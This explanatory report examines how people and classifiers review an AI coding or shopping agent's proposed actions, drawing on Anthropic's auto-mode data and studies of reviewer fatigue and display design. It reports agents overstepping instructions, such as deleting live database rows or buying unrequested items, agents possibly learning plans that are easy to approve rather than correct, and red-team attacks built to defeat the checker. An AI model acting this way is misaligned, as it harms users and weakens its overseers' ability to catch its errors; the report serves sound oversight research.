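Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the test on its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a separate model that judges each action) replaces most of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

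Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

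| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused just 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start, although fatigue is a simpler explanation.

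Anthropic sells Claude Code, and these results support a change to that product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about, and approving it may have been a reasonable way to get on with the task. The 13.6% refusal rate could therefore be too low for people at work. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more likely to refuse.

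The classifier's 89% may not hold in real work either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

Testers also had to approve every action, rather than only the uncertain ones, so they had no particular reason to expect any given action to be dangerous. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions and refused 8% of the safe ones. They caught 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, even though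 many of those actions looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps. The tasks and participants differed too much between the two studies to attribute the whole gap to how common the errors were.

The table puts these catch rates into the running example, where the gate escalates 350 of the agent's 500 wrong actions.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Escalated errors stopped | Wrong actions carried out |
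|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 280 | 220 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 158 | 342 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 48 | 452 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 18 | 482 |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of the wrong actions that the gate sends them, they approve about 302, twice the number of silent errors. The shop would pay for 1,000 reviews a month, and the agent would still carry out nine in ten of its wrong actions.

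### Approvals on real projects

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if 5% of an agent's actions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 95% of them. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent sometimes presents before it starts work. They may look harder at a plan because it determines the rest of the task, but they may also reject more plans because a plan contains more to disagree with.

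A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. For instance, a prompt to run a script may not show what the script does. These are all reports of harm, so they don't measure how often skipping the prompts leads to harm.

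Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

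This comparison covers real projects with real consequences, but it is weaker than the experiment in other ways. The figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would be smaller even if the agent did as much damage. Users also chose their mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The data came only from users who had agreed to share it, and a model, not a person, judged the harm.

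Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, that would show the benefit of replacing most human approvals with a classifier, not that people review better when asked less often.

### When people stop looking closely

Two studies from October 2026 asked people how they decide when to look closely at an agent's actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

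| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Attention seemed to drop for several reasons in the interviews. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but stopped worrying after seeing many similar requests. Another said that reading and approving each one "really is exhausting". A third, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Practitioners also relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been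 with their own files.

These accounts also suggest that people don't approve everything by reflex. Most respondents say they look harder at risky actions, and 61.7% say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But these are self-reports from volunteers, almost half of whom claimed to read requests carefully. People who skim may not notice that a request is risky.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, including students and employed people, for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Some deliberately checked less when the stakes were low, which can be a sensible use of time. Others noticed only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

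The researchers then tested this kind of jolt with 36 people, who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that the supplied checks missed, and in two others the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so the result is fragile, but it suggests that the alertness an error produces can fade after a single success.

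If so, the mix of cases in a queue matters as well as its length. In the running example's queue, where 35% of actions are wrong, a reviewer would see about two correct actions between errors on average. If reviewers saw all 10,000 actions, the average would be 19. However, a wrong action can keep a reviewer alert only if the reviewer recognises it or hears about it later.

### Fewer prompts, and more of them wrong

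The argument for a gate is that the reviewer sees fewer actions, and a larger share of them are wrong. If the shop's reviewer works 20 days a month, the gate cuts reviews from 500 a day to 50. Anthropic's result suggests that people catch more errors early in a session, so a shorter queue should help. But a reviewer who did all 50 in one sitting would still reach about the point at which Anthropic's testers stopped only 5% of errors.

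Evidence for the second effect comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

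The low-prevalence effect also affects experts. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe placed the same mammograms among ordinary clinical cases, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce.

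*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where a target was present 1% to 30% of the time with searches where one was present about half the time. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was none, but their ability to tell a target from other items didn't consistently change. The shifts were larger in smaller experiments, possibly because journals favored striking results, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

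This means that when a gate raises the share of errors in the queue, reviewers should stop more of them partly because they become more suspicious. They would then also block correct actions more often. A higher catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgment, and an operator also has to count wrongly blocked actions.

The effect of rarity may also be weaker in an approval queue than in the laboratory. It was larger when participants learned after every search whether they had been right, since this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. People who review refunds seldom get feedback that quickly. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made little difference without such feedback. If rarity matters less to reviewers who get no feedback, they will also benefit less from a gate that makes errors common among the actions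 they review.

The effects of rarity and fatigue may overlap. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which a long run of correct refunds could also cause.

Even in a queue full of errors, some kinds of error will be rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, the shop's reviewers might see hundreds of refunds for parcels that had in fact arrived and become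 good at catching them, yet miss the one refund that goes to a stranger's account.

None of these search experiments involved an agent's actions, and looking for a weapon among other objects differs from judging a proposal that comes with a reason to accept it. It is therefore a plausible inference, not a tested result, that a gate helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors by making errors more common among the actions they review.

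### A comparison with fewer prompts

The closest test on agents gives this inference little support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

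One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and escalated ten to the reviewers, including all seven that went too far. The model judged each action against the task and didn't use the agent's stated confidence, but reviewers were in much the same position as they would be with a confidence gate that ranks actions well.

| | Asked about every action | Asked after a model's screening |
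|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts for actions that went too far | 39% | 70% |
| Such actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |
| Average total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

People who saw fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each one instead of 8, but approved slightly more of the actions that went too far. The groups were so small that the difference in approvals could easily be chance. The screening saved some time, but there was no sign that it improved people's decisions.

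Asking less often could still help in the running example. In the study, errors were already common when people saw every action, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. A gate that raises the share of errors from 5% to 35%, and cuts thousands of prompts, changes much more. Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. Most people in both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

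A third group wrote its own rules before the day began. For spending money and three other kinds of action, these people chose whether the agent could always act, could never act or had to ask. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They approved each of the seven excessive actions more often than the other groups did, yet felt about as much in control. Having written rules may have made them less watchful. But people who had banned an action were never asked about it, so those who were asked tended to be more open to it. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, though the group's overall result was similar without them.

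### Actions without a warning

A gate could also make people less careful about the actions it doesn't flag. If the agent asks only when it is unsure, a supervisor may take the absence of a question as evidence that an action is right. The same assumption could affect staff who are supposed to look through a log of auto-approved refunds, or a colleague who later relies on the agent's records.

The programming experiment comes closest to showing this with an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. Some still took a pass as proof that the code was correct, including one who ran the checks, saw them pass and "assumed the solution was correct". In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

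Passing checks were only one cause. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did at least one further check, but it was often a general one, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. The experiment had no group that saw the same code without a passing check, so it can't show how much the pass itself made participants less careful.

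Two experiments in other fields suggest the same thing. Radiologists in the British screening experiment found fewer cancers when an AI had failed to mark them, and students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events that their aid didn't announce. It is reasonable to expect that reviewers would also miss errors that a confidence gate didn't flag, but neither experiment tested such a gate.

### A queue that is still mostly correct

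Whether asking less often helps depends most on how well the gate finds errors. A poor gate gives reviewers little of the benefit of a queue with a higher share of errors. With an AUROC of 0.62, as in one of the coding tests, the shop's 1,000 escalated actions would include only about 95 errors. Because more than nine in ten would be correct, reviewers might learn to approve them by habit.

Yan found a small version of this problem in software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules can block, for example, every tool that deletes things. In a simulation, the software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes got through because they were high-confidence answers, which were not sent to a person.

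In the running example, suppose reviewers who see all 10,000 actions catch 13.6% of the 500 errors, or 68. If a gate sends them only 1,000 actions, they must catch more than 68 errors in that queue for the gate to stop more errors than reviewing every action would.

| AUROC of the confidence score | Errors among 1,000 escalated actions | Catch rate needed to stop 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 95 | 72% |
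| 0.69 | 130 | 52% |
| 0.90 | 318 | 21% |
| 0.92 (running example) | 350 | 19% |

If the gate ranks actions well, a modest improvement in reviewers' catch rate could plausibly let it stop more errors than full review, with a tenth of the work. People who faced many errors caught 45% of them with a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and 54% after the screening in Yan's experiment. With an AUROC of 0.62, reviewers would need a catch rate of 72%. Only the best of the four kinds of prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested reached that level, at 76%, and half of the actions in that experiment were unsafe, compared with fewer than one in ten in this queue.

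The gate compares better with full review if reviewing every action tires people. If full reviewers caught only 5% of the errors among 10,000 actions, they would stop 25. To match that, reviewers using the gate would need to catch 26% of the errors sent to them with the poorest ranking in the table, and 7% with the best. No experiment has measured the same reviewers with and without a confidence gate when errors are rare, so an operator would have to measure both catch rates on its own actions.

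## How can review be arranged so that people catch more errors?

The best-supported change is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict. Telling them the AI is unsure has helped in one task and caused new errors in another, and displaying a confidence score has seldom made decisions more accurate. An operator can also change which actions reach a person, for example by having a second model check each action.

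### Telling reviewers that the AI is unsure

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI's confidence had been too low for it to classify any of the 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

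| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred to a person | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper. The notice helped a little, and adding the prediction cancelled most of the gain. When people saw a wrong prediction without the notice, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

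Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. If so, the benefit may fade in an approval queue, where every case comes with the same notice. The researchers doubt that the result will hold for other tasks or for experts.

A notice can also mislead. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Up to three conditions could be causing it, and an AI made a separate prediction for each. For one group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so this gate was better than any real one.

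| Decisions about the affected conditions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed ones. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Or the conditions the AI did predict may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the experiment was too small to test that difference.

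In the shop's queue, a reviewer could make the same mistake with a field that the agent left blank. If the agent reports on the delivery and the amount but not the receiving account, the reviewer may assume the account is fine.

### Displaying the confidence score

A reviewer could in principle use the agent's confidence to decide how closely to check each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, participants chose whether to keep it or use an AI's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how often the AI was right on similar profiles.

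People who saw the scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, as they should, but their final predictions were no more accurate. On average, participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants could tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but they had no better answer to replace its prediction with. Reviewers therefore need something that the agent lacks, such as access to another database or experience with fraud.

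Later results are mostly similar. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer, and that its influence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. The paper also cites a 2020 medical experiment in which confidence scores did improve diagnoses. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after, though the explanation made them more confident.

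Showing reviewers a confidence score probably helps even less when a confidence gate is in place, because they see only the cases that scored below the threshold. Those scores cover a narrower range, so they are less useful for deciding which cases deserve the most attention.

### Evidence without a verdict

The experiments closest to a confidence gate are in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI's confidence was measured as the share of its 50 attempts that agreed, not as a number it stated. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Having people judge only those sentences, and the AI judge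 the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied what people saw when they judged the doubtful sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy.

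When people saw only the evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases where the AI was right, and they did no worse than usual where it was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led people to follow wrong verdicts. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

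In a further round, sending the doubtful sentences to people who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of these people had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. By a later round, individuals' unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. At that point, seeing the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. An operator therefore has to keep testing a display as reviewers gain experience.

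At the shop, this suggests showing reviewers the carrier's record and the account details beside each case, without the agent's argument for the refund. In the DeepMind experiments the AI chose the passages, but here ordinary code should fetch the records, because an agent that has misread a case may also choose misleading evidence.

Giving reviewers more information can also help. Hossain and colleagues compared a conventional approval prompt with three fuller ones. One added the exact details of the action. The other two also added the relevant policy and the agent's earlier steps, which one listed in chronological order and the other arranged to show their combined effect. The best of the three raised the share of unsafe actions that reviewers caught from 45% to 76%, though only 20 people used each version. At the higher rate, the shop's reviewers would stop 266 of the 350 wrong actions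 in the queue.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a new, clearer display of its steps. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Another approach is to make reviewers reach their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing measures that worked best.

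In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) show why deciding before seeing the AI's answer may not be enough. They had 150 people read witness statements and rate how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI gave its own rating, which was wrong in one of three cases. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the other half saw it afterwards.

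In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% were right, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. Few people accepted the wrong rating outright, but many chose "medium" as a compromise between the AI and the witnesses.

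A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, gave the same result. At the confirming step, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. The participants were members of the public, and the first experiment included only one wrong rating per person.

Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having another person settle disagreements. The shop could ask a reviewer how much the customer should receive, record the answer, and have code compare it with the agent's proposal. The reviewer would never have to defend the answer against the agent. If reviewers disagreed with the agent only on the 280 wrong actions they now stop, a second person would settle 280 cases, on top of the 1,000 first reviews. The real number would be higher, because reviewers who hadn't seen the proposal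 would also get some cases wrong that the agent got right. Each first review would also take longer.

### Does working with agents wear down reviewers' abilities?

Better displays may not be enough if reviewers' skills decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies build and use agents makes this worse. An agent produces plans, searches and actions faster than a reviewer can read them. The reviewer approves many routine requests and starts to skim. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the reviewer's skills sharp, so the reviewer becomes less able to recognise a serious error.

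They add that approvals can feed back into training. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over correct ones. A tired reviewer's approvals would then help make the agent harder to review.

This position paper presents the training loop only as a possibility, and it relies on existing evidence from Bainbridge's work on automation, developers' accounts of losing touch with code they have to review, and an early experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but testing it directly would require following the same reviewers through months of approvals and measuring the share of errors they catch.

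Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The DeepMind raters did get better with experience, which complicates this reply. But they were checking facts themselves, often without help, rather than approving an agent's proposals. Their improvement fits the view that people keep a skill by using it.

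Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs can help, but not that they will solve the problem. They point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The experiments on explanations support them on this.

### Reasons, shorter sessions and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, and the evidence for them varies.

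The system could require reviewers to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before they approve a high-stakes action. The cognitive forcing experiments suggest that making people think can help, but the measures they are known for are having people decide before they see the advice, making them wait for it, and letting them choose when to see it. Reviewers could also paste the same answer into every case. The shop could instead ask for a fact that appears only in the carrier's record, such as the delivery date, which would at least show that someone had opened the record.

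Splitting the shop's 50 daily reviews into two or more sittings may help, because Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. However, no one has shown that a break restores reviewers' ability to catch errors.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. This is a reasonable inference from research on fatigue and skill, but they cite no trial of rotation with people who approve agents' actions.

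Two studies give some support to having reviewers regularly work without the AI. The Polish doctors found fewer growths on their own after their clinics introduced AI, and the DeepMind raters improved with practice. Neither study tested a practice schedule. For the shop, the practice would have to include some of the ordinary refunds that the gate approves.

The person who approves an action shouldn't be someone who benefits if it goes ahead. Separating these roles addresses the reviewer's motive more than their attention. It would help when a developer is hurrying to meet a deadline, but a small team may have nobody else who understands the work.

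The paper also proposes measuring whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measures without reviewing any better.

### Other ways to choose what people see

The shop can choose which actions to send for review based on how serious and reversible they are, rather than on the agent's confidence. This works for rare and serious actions, such as deleting an account, but it doesn't distinguish one small refund from another, so the shop would have to review all of them or none.

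An operator can also compare several models, or several attempts by one model, and escalate when they disagree. In the DeepMind experiments, agreement among 50 attempts worked well as a measure of confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among 20 attempts by GPT-5-mini with the model's average stated confidence, and found that stated confidence gave slightly more accurate probabilities after recalibration. But checking for agreement can miss an error that all the models share, as it did in the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

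A separate model can check the action itself. It may use different information than the agent did and address a narrower question, such as whether the customer asked for this refund.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a checking model and doesn't use the agent's stated confidence. According to Anthropic, the agent needs no check to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and undo the changes. The checking model judges everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

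The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards approval, or the results of the agent's tools, such as web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. It compares each action with more than 20 rules, which prohibit things like destroying data, sending private data elsewhere or switching off security logs. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete the shared copies.

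The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. That suits a system designed to avoid interruptions, but an operator with reviewers available might prefer the fast filter alone. If these rates held for the shop, the fast filter alone would send reviewers about 1,275 actions, including 467 of the 500 wrong ones. Both stages together would send about 453, including 415 wrong ones. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because they come from coding and the second column covers only 52 cases. A checker without access to tool results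 also couldn't read the carrier's record, so it would miss many refunds for parcels that had arrived.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, according to Anthropic. If no user is present, the program stops. A person therefore gets involved after repeated blocks, not when the agent says it is unsure. The checker cannot approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the organisation. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

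Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, where the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. But Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the checker, so 7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

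### Should stated confidence remain part of the gate?

An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect, and in the simulated online shop, higher confidence generally went with better outcomes. It can also reveal a doubt that a checker can't detect, such as when two customers have the same name. If low confidence can send an action to a person but high confidence can never cancel a checker's warning, an inaccurate score may waste reviewers' time but won't approve anything the checker would have stopped.

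That wasted time can be substantial. Suppose a checker flags 80% of the shop's errors, and the shop also escalates the 1,000 actions with the lowest stated confidence. Assume that the two methods miss errors independently, that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, and that the checker raises no false alarms.

| AUROC of stated confidence | Errors that only stated confidence finds | Extra reviews | Extra reviews per error stopped |
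|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (running example) | 70 | 720 | 13 |
| 0.62 (a coding test) | 19 | 924 | 61 |

If a wrong refund costs as much as 20 reviews, keeping stated confidence pays in the first row but not in the second.

The case for replacing confidence as the way to choose what people review is strongest where its ranking is near chance. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's confidence to choose which of 952 questions people should answer, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Only 8.9% of the questions were ones that people got right and the AI got wrong, and confidence was poor at finding them. On three sets of questions about detecting deception or sabotage, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.50, the level expected by chance. The participants weren't experts, so better reviewers could have raised accuracy more, but only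 with a score that could find the questions where they were needed.

Text that misleads the agent can also distort its stated confidence. Anthropic found that its checker performed worse on overreaching actions when it was given the agent's messages and tool results. This is some evidence for keeping the check separate from the agent's account.

The main objection to a checking model is that it only moves trust from one machine to another. Auto mode's checker is itself a Claude model and may miss the same errors as the agent. Suppose again that a checker flags 400 of the shop's 500 wrong actions. If its misses are independent of the confidence gate's, using both leaves about 30 silent errors. If the agent was confident about all 100 errors the checker misses, 100 remain.

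One practical advantage of a checker is that the operator can choose what it sees and what question it answers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An operator can respond to that kind of failure by requiring explicit consent for the action, whereas a stated confidence of 0.93 doesn't show what went wrong.

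## How should a confidence gate be validated?

An operator should validate the gate and its reviewers as one system by measuring the share of all actions that are wrong and still take effect. Past cases can provide a first estimate, but only live use shows how reviewers behave, so the operator should release the gate in stages. After release, the operator can keep the estimate up to date with random audits and seeded errors.

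### The share of wrong actions carried out

A wrong action takes effect if either the gate or a reviewer approves it. The share of all actions that are wrong and carried out is therefore

coverage × silent-error rate + escalated share × error rate in the queue × (1 − catch rate),

where the silent-error rate is the share of auto-approved actions that are wrong. In the running example, the first part is 0.9 × 0.0167 = 0.015 and the second is 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.007. The total is 0.022, or 220 of the 10,000 actions.

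A calibration score can't replace this figure because it doesn't measure the reviewers. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 13.6%, the agent's calibration would stay the same, but the share of wrong actions carried out would rise from 2.2% to 4.5%. Calibration error is also a poor measure of the first part of the formula, since an agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right actions from wrong ones.

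The formula doesn't count the correct actions that reviewers block or the hours they spend reviewing. A reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so the operator has to report wrongly blocked actions and review hours alongside the error figure. Where some errors do much more harm than others, each type of action needs its own calculation.

### Plotting errors against coverage

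In the first stage, the agent reprocesses past cases with known outcomes and states its confidence in each. The operator ranks the cases by confidence and, for each possible threshold, plots the error rate among the cases above it against the share of all cases they make up (the coverage). *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes this risk-coverage curve and notes that ranking cases at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate.

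The ten refunds used earlier to calculate AUROC give a curve with only three points, because a threshold can't separate refunds with the same confidence. Four had a confidence of 0.95 and one of them was wrong, so the error rate is 25% at 40% coverage. Adding the four at 0.80 raises the error rate to 37.5% at 80% coverage, and with all ten it is 40%. If an agent states only a few round numbers, the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

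The next table gives a curve for the running example, using the same bell-curve assumption as before and a constant catch rate of 80%.

| Coverage | Silent errors | Error rate among auto-approved actions | Wrong actions that reviewers approve | All wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 |
| 95% | 239 | 2.5% | 52 | 291 |
| 90% | 150 | 1.7% | 70 | 220 |
| 80% | 75 | 0.9% | 85 | 160 |
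| 50% | 13 | 0.3% | 97 | 110 |

Cutting coverage from 90% to 50% almost eliminates silent errors but makes the review queue five times as long. Reviewers still approve about 97 wrong actions, and they would approve more if the longer queue lowered their catch rate. The risk-coverage curve alone would make the lower coverage look better than it is, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers approve.

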